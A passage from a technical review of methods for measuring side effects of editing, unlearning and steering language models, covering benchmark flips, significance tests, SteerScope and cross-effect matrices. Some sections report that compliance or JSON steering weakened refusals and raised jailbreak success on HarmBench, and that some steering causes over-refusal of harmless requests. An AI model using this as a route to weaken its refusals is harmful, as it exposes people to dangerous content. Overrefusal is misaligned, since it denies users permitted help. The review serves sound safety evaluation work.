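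The objection is much stronger for plain questions close to the target, like the boundary questions in biology. A retrained model would help show which losses removal requires, but one is rarely available. As a partial substitute, Ling and colleagues used a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data from the start. On harmless questions that followed a hazardous one, RA² gave answers closer to those of both the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart than other unlearning methods did. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional map of answer probabilities, on which distances can be misleading.

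Without a reference of this kind, developers have to decide which nearby questions the model can get worse at answering, and they should decide before seeing the results. Someone removing dangerous virology knowledge might accept worse answers about how viruses copy themselves but insist on good answers about vaccines. Some questions will remain in dispute because, as Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no clear boundary between people or subjects that share attributes. Testers can report the results for those questions separately.

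## Benchmark suites for general ability

Questions close to the target show how an edit affects related behaviour. Developers also need to know whether the edited model can still do other tasks, such as solving arithmetic problems or summarising a meeting. They usually check this by running a benchmark suite before and after the edit.

### From changed predictions to lost ability

A benchmark suite scores a model's finished answers, whereas KL divergence measures how far its predictions moved, and the two can give very different impressions of the same model. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) covers 802 altered copies of 19 open models, most of them compressed to save memory. Two copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same divergence from the original on GSM8K, 0.10 nats, and changed the most likely token about equally often, but one lost 33.3 points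 of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Both copies came from pruning, which sets some weights to zero. One method removed the smallest weights, and the other selected weights by both their size and how strongly the model uses them.

Some changed tokens are harmless, such as "so" in place of "therefore", while a wrong digit can make every later step wrong. Small changes also add up over a long answer. If an edit adds a 2 per cent chance of a fatal error at each step, a one-step answer is still right 98 per cent of the time, but a 20-step solution is right only 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). A suite that includes long problems can detect this cumulative effect.

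*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind for knowledge editing. It applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA models, then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including school mathematics, dialogue and summarising. Scores tended to fall as the number of edits grew. A single edit with KN, a method that alters individual neurons linked to a fact, reduced a LLaMA model's scores on all eight tasks to nearly zero. Gu and colleagues concluded that the methods change the weights too much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps only the parts of an update that are largest relative to the existing weights, and retained over 94 per cent of the editing performance.

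Later editing methods allow far more edits, though the result still depends on details such as the reference text. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B could still do school mathematics after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, but only when they protected its old knowledge using text the model had generated instead of Wikipedia.

Suites take a long time to run, so testers often shorten them. The Butterfly Effect study, for example, used 4 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Damage confined to the other 53 would not have affected its MMLU scores.

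### Subjects hidden in a total

Even the full MMLU score can hide a collapse in accuracy on one subject. Thaker and colleagues reprint the original WMDP results for RMU on Zephyr-7B and compare RMU with their own filter, a classifier that recognises hazardous questions and leaves the model unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| MMLU questions | Unedited | RMU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
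| All subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 54.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 49.4 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 66.0 |

RMU reduced virology accuracy to the level of guessing, but the MMLU total fell by only one point. Only 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions are on virology, so losing 44 correct answers there lowers the total by 0.3 points. Getting every virology question wrong would lower it by only 0.6 points. WMDP lists virology and computer security among the subjects that unlearning should preserve, so these losses are damage by WMDP's standard.

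The total can also favour the wrong edit. RMU scored three points higher than the filter overall, although the filter preserved virology and computer security far better and blocked about as much hazardous biology. The comparison is not quite fair, because Thaker and colleagues trained the filter on half of the test questions and measured these scores on the other half. The filter also blocked much less hazardous computer-security knowledge. Still, a developer who cared about virology would want to see the separate scores before choosing.

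### Flips that cancel

If an edit turns 5 per cent of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10 per cent of the answers have changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this pattern in compressed models. They tested six compression schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of the original model's, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped, meaning they changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another as flips would have made the MMLU figure 43 per cent larger.

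Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel surprisingly well, given that a right answer on a four-option question can go wrong in three ways but a wrong answer can be corrected in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's confidence. When Llama2-70b answered an MMLU question correctly, the probability of its chosen option exceeded that of the runner-up by 0.758 on average, compared with 0.434 when it answered incorrectly. Small disturbances mostly swap options that are nearly tied, so wrong answers change more often. One 4-bit compression scheme changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

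At those rates, a model with an original accuracy of 60 per cent would lose 3.0 points and change its wrong answers on another 5.3 per cent of the questions. If half of those changed answers became right, the model would gain 2.6 points, and its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points.

An edit may not act like random noise, so its flips may cancel less well. Most of them still canceled after Usama and Qadir's medical update.

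Whether cancelled flips matter depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, since they may or may not lead to visibly worse results. They did find worse written answers: GPT-4 graded the 4-bit Llama2-70b at 7.02 out of 10 in conversation, against 7.43 for the original, although the two had nearly the same MMLU accuracy. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. They therefore report changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. Anyone who has saved the individual answers can do the same without rerunning the benchmark.

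Some flips are only lucky guesses that a model fails to repeat. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these. If a is the accuracy and k the number of options, they expect luck alone to turn this share of answers from right to wrong:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

With four options and 60 per cent accuracy before and after, the formula gives 5.3 per cent, enough to explain the whole 5 per cent in the example above. It assumes that the model makes a new guess each time. That is more plausible in their experiments, where models wrote out their reasoning with random sampling, than in a test that always takes the most likely letter. Usama and Qadir's reruns with other batch sizes showed that an unedited model mostly repeats its guesses in such a test.

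For a narrow edit, then, the correction could remove real damage from the count, so measuring the noise directly is safer. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, does this by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders and counting the flips.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions someone could ask, so its scores have sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test of n questions with accuracy a:

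$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent on 2,000 questions has a standard error of 1.1 points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 2.1 points. If a tester treats the scores before and after an edit as independent, the interval for their difference is plus or minus 3.0 points.

But the scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. If the sample happens to be hard, it is hard for both. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking only at the questions where the marks differ. Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. Then

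$$\text{fall in accuracy}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

where the approximation holds if b and c are fairly close. On 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to plus or minus 1.4 points if 10 per cent of the answers flipped and 0.6 points if 2 per cent did.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) build a test on this idea by adapting McNemar's 1947 test. If the change did not lower the model's true accuracy, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose 120 answers went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, so that accuracy fell by 2 points. The chance of getting at least 120 heads in 200 tosses is about 0.3 per cent, so the fall is probably real. A tester who treated the scores as independent would have dismissed it, because 2 points is within the margin of error of plus or minus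 3.0 points.

Kübler and colleagues used McNemar's test to show that a compressed Llama-3.1 8B had become worse, although its accuracy had fallen by only 0.79 per cent. They rightly criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating differences of up to 2 per cent as negligible, and for overlooking that answers also flip when the model is unchanged. However, McNemar's test detects only a net loss, so it would miss 100 flips in each direction. Testers should therefore publish both flip counts, b and c, as well as the test result.

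To save time, they also suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, which cut the MMLU Pro benchmark by almost half. This suits compression better than editing. Answers the model gives confidently are the least likely to flip under small random disturbances, but an edit can change them too, as Usama and Qadir's news-labelling update did, and a tester would most want to find those changes.

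The formulas above also assume that the questions are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this dependence, the standard error was three times larger.

Scores for individual subjects have more sampling error than the total because each subject has fewer questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that a paired test's chance of detecting a real difference depends on the number of questions, how often the models agree, and the size of the difference. With MMLU's 166 virology questions and a flip rate of 10 per cent, accuracy has to fall by about 6 points to give an 80 per cent chance of detection at the usual 5 per cent significance level. RMU's fall of 26.5 points is unmistakable, but a fall of 3 points would probably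 go unnoticed, so a developer who cares about virology needs more virology questions than MMLU contains. Testing all 57 subjects at the 5 per cent level would also produce about three false alarms for a harmless edit.

### SteerScope

Steering needs a broad check too, because the added direction can affect everything the model writes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced a suite for this, SteerScope, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its replies, using the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Nineteen of the methods were forms of activation steering, two used prompts and two used fine-tuning. Nearly all the methods covered 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of training replies in which one reply expressed the concept and the other did not.

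SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures the target: GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly a reply expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects:

- Language and instructions: fluency, relevance to the user's request, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.
- Knowledge and reasoning: MMLU, the mathematics test MATH, and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.
- Safety and reliability: a test of truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success rate of jailbreaks, and the refusal rate for harmless requests.

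The other three metrics measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples are in that data.

For an overall comparison, Yang, Jiang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one composite score:

$$C=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{M_j(\text{before})-M_j(\text{after})}{s_j}$$

Here M_j is the score on metric j, and s_j is the width of its scale, such as 2 for fluency. The sign is reversed for metrics where lower is better. A composite of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by 10 per cent of their scales on average.

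They then varied the strength of each adjustable method and plotted the composite against concept expression. Stronger steering generally increased both. They compared the activation steering methods with Prompt Steering, in which a language model writes a short instruction to mention the concept and the tester puts it before the user's request. No activation steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering without also having a worse composite.

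Prompting is therefore not the best choice for every purpose. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, expressed concepts more strongly than Prompt Steering did. It raised expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs a strong effect might accept that drawback. Part of it may come from the target itself. The training replies and the steering prompts both put the concept first, even where it doesn't fit the question, so a reply that strays from the question to the concept does what the developer asked but loses marks for relevance.

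When Yang, Jiang and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each side effect, the rankings often disagreed. Agreement was mixed on the smaller model and generally better on the larger one. The ranking by refusal rate for harmless requests was an exception, as it was almost unrelated, or even opposite, to most of the others. They suggest that the smaller model may have been too weak at some tasks for damage to show, because a score near the level of guessing cannot fall much further. The Butterfly Effect study reported the same problem on two question-answering tests, where scores reached the bottom early while perplexity kept rising.

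Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores on the smaller model. Reversing the steering direction removed the gains or turned them into losses, which suggests that the gains came from the concept itself and not from slightly disturbing the model in general. The composite counts such a gain as negative damage, so it can offset a loss elsewhere.

### What equal weighting assumes

An equal-weight average counts the same loss equally on every metric. If one ability fell from perfect to zero and the other ten metrics stayed the same, the composite would be 1/11, or 0.09. That is better than A-PSR's 0.12, although most people would prefer a slightly worse model to one that could no longer write fluently.

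The composite is even less sensitive to losses on multiple-choice tests. If a model's MMLU score falls from 60 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, the composite rises by only 0.03.

The number of metrics in each area also affects how much weight that area gets. SteerScope groups the eleven metrics into five for task abilities, five for safety and reliability, and one for language quality. Adding a third bias test would give bias more weight even if nobody had decided that it mattered more.

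Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether their main finding depended on weighting the metrics equally by drawing a million random sets of weights. For each set, they checked whether any other method beat Prompt Steering on both concept expression and the composite. No method did when the weights were nearly equal. When all weightings were equally likely, Prompt Steering was unbeaten in 99.83 per cent of draws on the smaller model and 99.92 per cent on the larger one. These figures dropped to 88.6 and 92.1 per cent when most of the weight was on a few metrics.

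The finding about prompting is therefore robust to the choice of weights, but this doesn't make the composite a good guide for every developer. The check doesn't cover the order of the other 22 methods. It is also weakest for a developer who cares mainly about one or two metrics, such as a company that needs a mathematics tutor.

SteerScope itself has a stricter kind of average, which it uses to choose each method's steering strength. It takes the harmonic mean of three ratings of a reply, for concept expression, relevance and fluency:

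$$O=\frac{3}{\dfrac1C+\dfrac1I+\dfrac1F}$$

In this formula, C is the rating for concept expression, I for relevance to the instruction, and F for fluency. The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero. For example, a fluent reply that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the question has ratings of 2, 0 and 2, so its harmonic mean is 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

A developer can apply the same idea to side effects by setting a maximum acceptable loss for each metric and using the composite only to choose among the edits that stay within every limit. Setting the limits still requires judgement, but a large gain in one ability can no longer make up for an unacceptable loss in another.

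### Other languages as a reference distribution

Most of the tests above are in English. Translating the prompts changes the reference distribution but not the tasks, so it can reveal damage that an English suite misses.

For this test, Yang, Jiang and colleagues used 50 concepts, with 20 requests for each in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so that an existing weakness in, say, Korean would not count as a side effect. The table shows results for five methods on the smaller model. Both measures use the scale from 0 to 2, and the figures for other languages are averages over the four non-English languages.

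| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

DiffMean, the basic form of activation steering, expressed the concept about as strongly in the other languages as in English, as did HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate the steering vector. But DiffMean's replies lost more than twice as much relevance in the other languages as in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have seen less than half of that side effect.

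The paper's main table covers the 13 methods that worked reasonably well in English, including the prompting and fine-tuning methods. Relevance loss was larger in the other languages for 11 of them, and fluency loss was larger for 9. On the larger model, relevance loss was larger in the other languages for 14 of the 15 methods that met the same standard. FLAS was one of the two exceptions on the smaller model, but its steering also became much weaker in the other languages, so its smaller side effect is not a strong reason to prefer it.

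These relevance scores come from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether a reply concerned the topic of the request. They do not measure whether the model followed detailed instructions, which IFEval tests. In an earlier study with the same scoring method, the judge's ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's ratings agreed with one another, but that comparison used five people who rated only 30 replies each. A developer could have native speakers check a sample of the replies in each language.

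Translated prompts also provide less independent evidence than the same number of distinct prompts. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains the same 250 questions in several languages, for a total of 2,500. When Miller grouped the translations of each question, the standard error nearly doubled. Adding languages shows whether an edit has different effects in them, but covering more subjects requires new questions.

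## Refusals, bias and other safety behaviour after steering and editing

SteerScope (Yang and colleagues) tests models on jailbreaks, refusals and social bias as well as MMLU. Many other checks on edited models use only exam questions and encyclopedia text, so a model could stop refusing entirely without changing its score.

Ong and colleagues, who chose their prompts to avoid this problem, also took care not to ask for the behaviour they were measuring. Their prompts for testing refusals, for example, make refusing a reasonable choice but do not mention it. A broad test of safety behaviour needs at least five kinds of input:

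| Kind of input | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful request | Explain step by step how to make counterfeit money. | Refuse |
| Borderline but legitimate request | A client has hired me to test their login page. How do attackers reuse stolen passwords? | Help, perhaps with a caution |
| Adversarial prompt | The counterfeiting request, reworded to get past a refusal | Refuse |
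| Question that invites bias | A man and his grandfather were in a phone shop. Which of them needed help? | Say that the story does not tell |
| Emotional distress | I haven't slept for four days and the newsreader keeps sending me messages. | Stay calm and suggest medical help |

The first two examples paraphrase prompts from published studies, and the last two are invented.

The results need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful requests and adversarial prompts. Only its results on borderline requests show that it has become useless.

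Distress is hard to sample, and it is easy to write a test that covers it only in name. The emotional-support example that Ong and colleagues give comes from a customer whose app has crashed for the third time. A model can respond well to that customer and still respond badly to someone in a mental health crisis.

### The cross-effect matrix

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues measured the side effects of steering on an unusually broad set of 67 behaviours. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on all 67. They used only the steering directions that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

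For each of the 96 prompts, they generated 20 replies, four at each of five steering strengths. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings for each prompt. The effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\cdot\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

where β̂ is the slope of the line for prompt p and w is the width of the range of strengths. The result is the average change in the rating from one end of the range to the other. The cross-effect matrix is the table of these effects for every pair of behaviours.

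After a correction for testing thousands of pairs, between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs were significantly linked, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the smallest effect the test could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points. Ong and colleagues built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, and the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

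Most of these links are not safety problems. A single pattern, how much the model elaborates, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. For example, a model steered to explain its policies more clearly also offers more unrequested suggestions, which few people would call dangerous.

How closely safety behaviours follow this pattern depends on the model. On the Gemma models, detection of harmful intent was among the behaviours least connected to it. On Qwen, strictness of refusal was more closely connected to it than about four fifths of the other behaviours were, so a developer who steers Qwen towards shorter or longer answers has particular reason to check its refusals.

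The steered replies were still fluent. With three exceptions on the smallest model, Ong and colleagues kept the steering strength low enough that the original model's perplexity on the steered text rose by at most 20 per cent. Nearly all the steered models would have passed this fluency check, including those with dozens of side effects. But the check doesn't test ability, so the matrix alone does not show that MMLU would have missed the changes.

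As a control, they steered in random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength, which changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. This suggests that the links come from the particular directions and not from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, and it provides little evidence about harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* cites earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions weakened a model's safety.

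### What 96 prompts cannot show

The six prompt sets contain no clearly harmful requests. The closest set mixes borderline requests with harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, many of them adapted from an existing test of excessive refusal. Ong and colleagues say they did not test resistance to jailbreaks.

The pooled average can also miss serious failures. Going from the strictest refusal to full compliance changes the rating by 3 points. If steering caused that change on 3 of the 96 prompts and left the others alone, the average effect would be

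$$\frac{3\times3}{96}\approx0.09$$

which is below the usual detection limit. Similarly, a behaviour that changes in only one of the six sets has to change by about 0.6 to 0.7 points there to reach the limit.

Sampling twenty replies to each prompt makes the slopes more precise but does not test the model in new situations. If a steered model handled all 16 borderline prompts correctly, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 17 per cent of similar prompts.

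One author rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the model's ratings. The two sets of ratings agreed well enough to meet the paper's standard on only four behaviours, including detection of harmful intent, which had perfect agreement on the ranking.

The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering often has side effects, but much weaker evidence that any particular steered model is safe. Assessing a model's safety requires testing it on harmful requests.

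### Steering for compliance or JSON output

*Steering Externalities* (February 2026) did this for two kinds of steering that a developer might use. One makes a model more willing to answer, and its direction comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a compliant and a refusing reply. The other makes the model write in JSON, and its direction comes from pairs of requests with and without a formatting instruction. Neither uses any harmful text.

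Compliance steering cut the refusal rate on harmless requests from 9 to 6 per cent on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2 to 0 per cent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 18 to 1 per cent on Gemma-7B-it. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON outputs by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The next test used the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. With compliance steering, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 2 to 38.5 per cent (another table in the paper gives 4 and 36). With JSON steering, Llama 2's rate rose from 0 to 11.5 per cent, or 46 requests.

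Automated jailbreak attacks drew out more harmful answers. One attack succeeded on 77 per cent of the requests against the unsteered Llama 2, 89 per cent against the JSON-steered version and 95 per cent against the compliance-steered version. Two other attacks also succeeded more often against the steered models, but the paper tried them on only 50 requests. With one of these, JSON steering raised the success rate from 10 to 14 per cent, a difference of two requests.

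The compliance results may overstate what would happen by accident. The paper chose the steering strength to give high answer quality on harmless questions and few refusals on 100 harmful ones. A developer with good intentions would not try to reduce refusals of harmful questions. The strength of JSON steering came from a formula instead, so its results are cleaner evidence of an accidental side effect.

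The measured size of the effect also depends on which judge classifies the replies. The paper tested each model on harmful questions from a second test, SORRY-Bench, and used two automatic judges to classify the replies. The table gives the percentage of questions refused.

| Model | Judge | Unsteered | Compliance | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Small classifier | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| Llama 2 | Language model | 90 | 83 | 86 |
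| Llama 3 | Small classifier | 25 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama 3 | Language model | 86 | 30 | 83 |
| Gemma | Small classifier | 85 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemma | Language model | 90 | 68 | 85 |

Every kind of steering reduced refusals, whether the replies were scored by a small classifier or a language model. But for the unsteered Llama 3, the classifier counted refusals on a quarter of the harmful questions, while the language model counted them on most. The classifier may miss refusals because of how Llama 3 words them. With the language model as judge, JSON steering lowered refusals by only 3 to 5 points. A tester should have people read a sample of replies before trusting either judge's results.

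The paper's check of general quality was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. This rate rose with compliance steering on all three models, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the damage and approved the change. However, the unsteered models won at most 2.5 per cent of their comparisons, so the test had little room to show a decline.

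The KL divergence peaked at the start of replies, most strongly for harmful requests but also for harmless ones. A tester who used only ordinary instructions would therefore have noticed a change, but not that it affected refusals. The study does not include MMLU scores or perplexity on generic text, so it does not show whether either would have changed.

A follow-up experiment on Llama 3 avoided most of the damage by building the direction from 50 harmless instructions with compliant replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. The model then gave harmful answers to 5 per cent of HarmBench prompts, compared with 36 per cent under pure compliance steering and 4 per cent without steering. It still refused only 1 per cent of harmless requests.

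### The same steering with and without an attack

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested nine steering targets, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They used six models with 3 to 32 billion weights and harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. They made each request plainly and with two simple attacks, and also ran MMLU and a factual recall test, TriviaQA.

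The first three columns of figures in the table below give the average absolute change in the harmful-answer rate, in points, over all behaviours and strengths. The last two give the largest change in accuracy among three of the behaviours at full strength.

| Model | Plain request | Attack A | Attack B | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
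| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

On the 14-billion-parameter model, steering changed the harmful-answer rate about six times as much under attack A as on plain requests. A tester who used only plain requests would have seen a few answers change and might have attributed this to chance. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57, and these extremes were far larger than the averages.

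Changes on the general benchmarks did not match the changes in safety. Llama 2 lost up to 8.5 points on MMLU, although its harmful-answer rate changed less than that of most other models. The two largest Qwen models had the largest safety changes, but their MMLU scores changed by at most 3.2 points. It is fairly clear that a general benchmark would have missed the damage to these two models.

Li and colleagues go further and describe accuracy on both benchmarks as virtually unchanged in all the models, but their figures support this only weakly. Gemma scored 22 per cent on MMLU before and after every kind of steering, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have shown a loss. Qwen 7B gained as much as 12.3 points, which may reflect a change in how it formatted its answers more than a change in what it knew.

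The TriviaQA results are even stranger, because each Qwen model's score was the same, to a tenth of a point, with no steering and in all six steered versions. Steering that changes how a model responds to harmful requests should alter at least a few answers about history and geography. The steering may not have been active during that test, so the zero changes in the table are weak evidence that factual recall was intact.

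### When fewer harmful answers are not an improvement

Steering the models in this study towards coordination with other AI systems lowered their harmful-answer rate, and so did steering them towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. Both would count as safety improvements in a test with only harmful requests.

On the Qwen models, however, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, so at least part of the apparent gain came from refusing more requests in general. By contrast, steering towards a "self-awareness" trait made the models refuse fewer harmless requests and give more harmful answers.

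Harmful and harmless requests belong in the same test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 5 of 100 harmless ones. If steering changes these numbers to 4 and 30, the model becomes safer on harmful requests but much less useful on harmless ones. The average of the two error rates rises from 7.5 to 17 per cent, but the rates should stay separate because a developer might accept the change for a children's product and reject it for a medical one.

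### Similarity to the refusal direction

Li and colleagues argue that a developer can largely tell from a steering vector itself whether it puts refusals at risk, which would save a lot of work. They took the average activation on harmful requests, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and chose the layer where the resulting direction best controlled refusals. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this direction and each steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

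Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction tended to produce more harmful answers. On plain requests, the correlation between a vector's similarity to that direction and the change in harmful answers was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. The correlation was just as strong under the attacks, except for one attack on the smallest model, where there was no correlation.

Ong and colleagues did not find that similarity predicted refusals. If it did, it should have correlated positively with the measured change in strictness of refusal. The estimated correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 for the three models, and the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals were between 0.06 and 0.19.

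Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. The difference in reference distributions is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues averaged ratings of strictness over 96 prompts, most of which gave the model little reason to refuse. The two groups also built their refusal directions differently, and Ong and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours, such as the use of analogies, which may affect refusals indirectly. Li and colleagues had only nine vectors for each model, which makes a strong correlation more likely to occur by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce one in so many models at once.

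In a further experiment, Li and colleagues found that a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction explains only part of the damage, even on harmful requests. Removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction typically shrank the average change in the harmful-answer rate by only 15 to 25 per cent in the models with more than 3 billion weights. On the 14-billion-weight model under attack A, the change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. They suggest that refusals depend on several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed.

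A vector that points strongly against refusal is therefore cause for concern, but a vector at right angles to it may still be harmful. Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast, which estimates how a vector will change by the time it reaches later layers and compares the result with the model's internal signs of each behaviour. Among the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. But for the four core safety behaviours, its predicted ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with the measured ranking on the two models for which they report it. The forecast might help a tester decide what to test first, but it cannot replace the tests.

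### Bias and social behaviour under a KL limit

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) provide a test of whether developers can prevent side effects by allowing only steering that barely changes ordinary predictions. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) or reduce social bias. In the standard setting, they rejected any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence exceeded 0.1 at the last token of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

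They then measured everything the steering was not supposed to change, using 18 datasets in all. Their summary is a root mean square:

$$E=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{after}}-y_d^{\text{before}}\big)^2}$$

where y is the score on dataset d and n is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, and it gives large changes extra weight. It also means that E measures change and not harm, because an improvement raises it as much as a loss does.

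Reasoning changed by less than 2 per cent in every case. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and normative judgements about morality and politics, changed by over 10 per cent on Llama and about 5 per cent on the other two models. Checking only KL divergence on ordinary instructions and a few reasoning tests would have missed the larger changes.

Part of the smaller difference may be noise. The social tests have about 110 prompts each, and the two main reasoning tests have 448 and 500. If 10 per cent of answers flipped at random in either direction, the score would typically change by about 3 points on 110 prompts and 1.4 points on 500. Noise of that size could explain much of a 5 per cent change in social behaviour, but not of a change of over 10 per cent. Noise affects the morality and politics tests less because they have 750 questions each.

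The KL limit was still useful, since side effects often more than doubled when Siu and colleagues removed it. In one case, no direction for removing refusals from Gemma passed the limit. But a limit of 0.1 is fairly loose. By the earlier calculation from Markov's inequality, nearly a third of confident decisions could flip even on the prompts where they measured KL, and the limit guarantees nothing about questions unlike those in Alpaca.

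The side effects of removing refusals varied too much between models for a simple rule. Removal made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to befriend users to keep them talking. Llama also did much worse on tests of everyday morality and of explicit bias, in which the model has to agree or disagree with toxic statements about demographic groups. Qwen's scores on both barely changed, so removing refusals does not necessarily make a model more bigoted.

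Attempts to reduce hallucinations were more worrying because the aim was harmless. Steering Llama to keep to the information in its prompt could partly remove its ability to refuse, make it far more biased and worsen its moral judgements. This happened in a setting that had no KL limit and steered only when a prompt resembled those the method was designed for. The same target shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

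Most of the attempts that reduced hallucinations had small side effects, and one method also improved some social behaviours on Llama. Steering against bias was less successful. It never closed more than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, and on Qwen a reduction in stereotyping could come with more agreement with toxic statements. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied steering against social bias in 2024. Yang and colleagues cite that study as evidence that concepts inside a model are not independent, so steering one can alter others.

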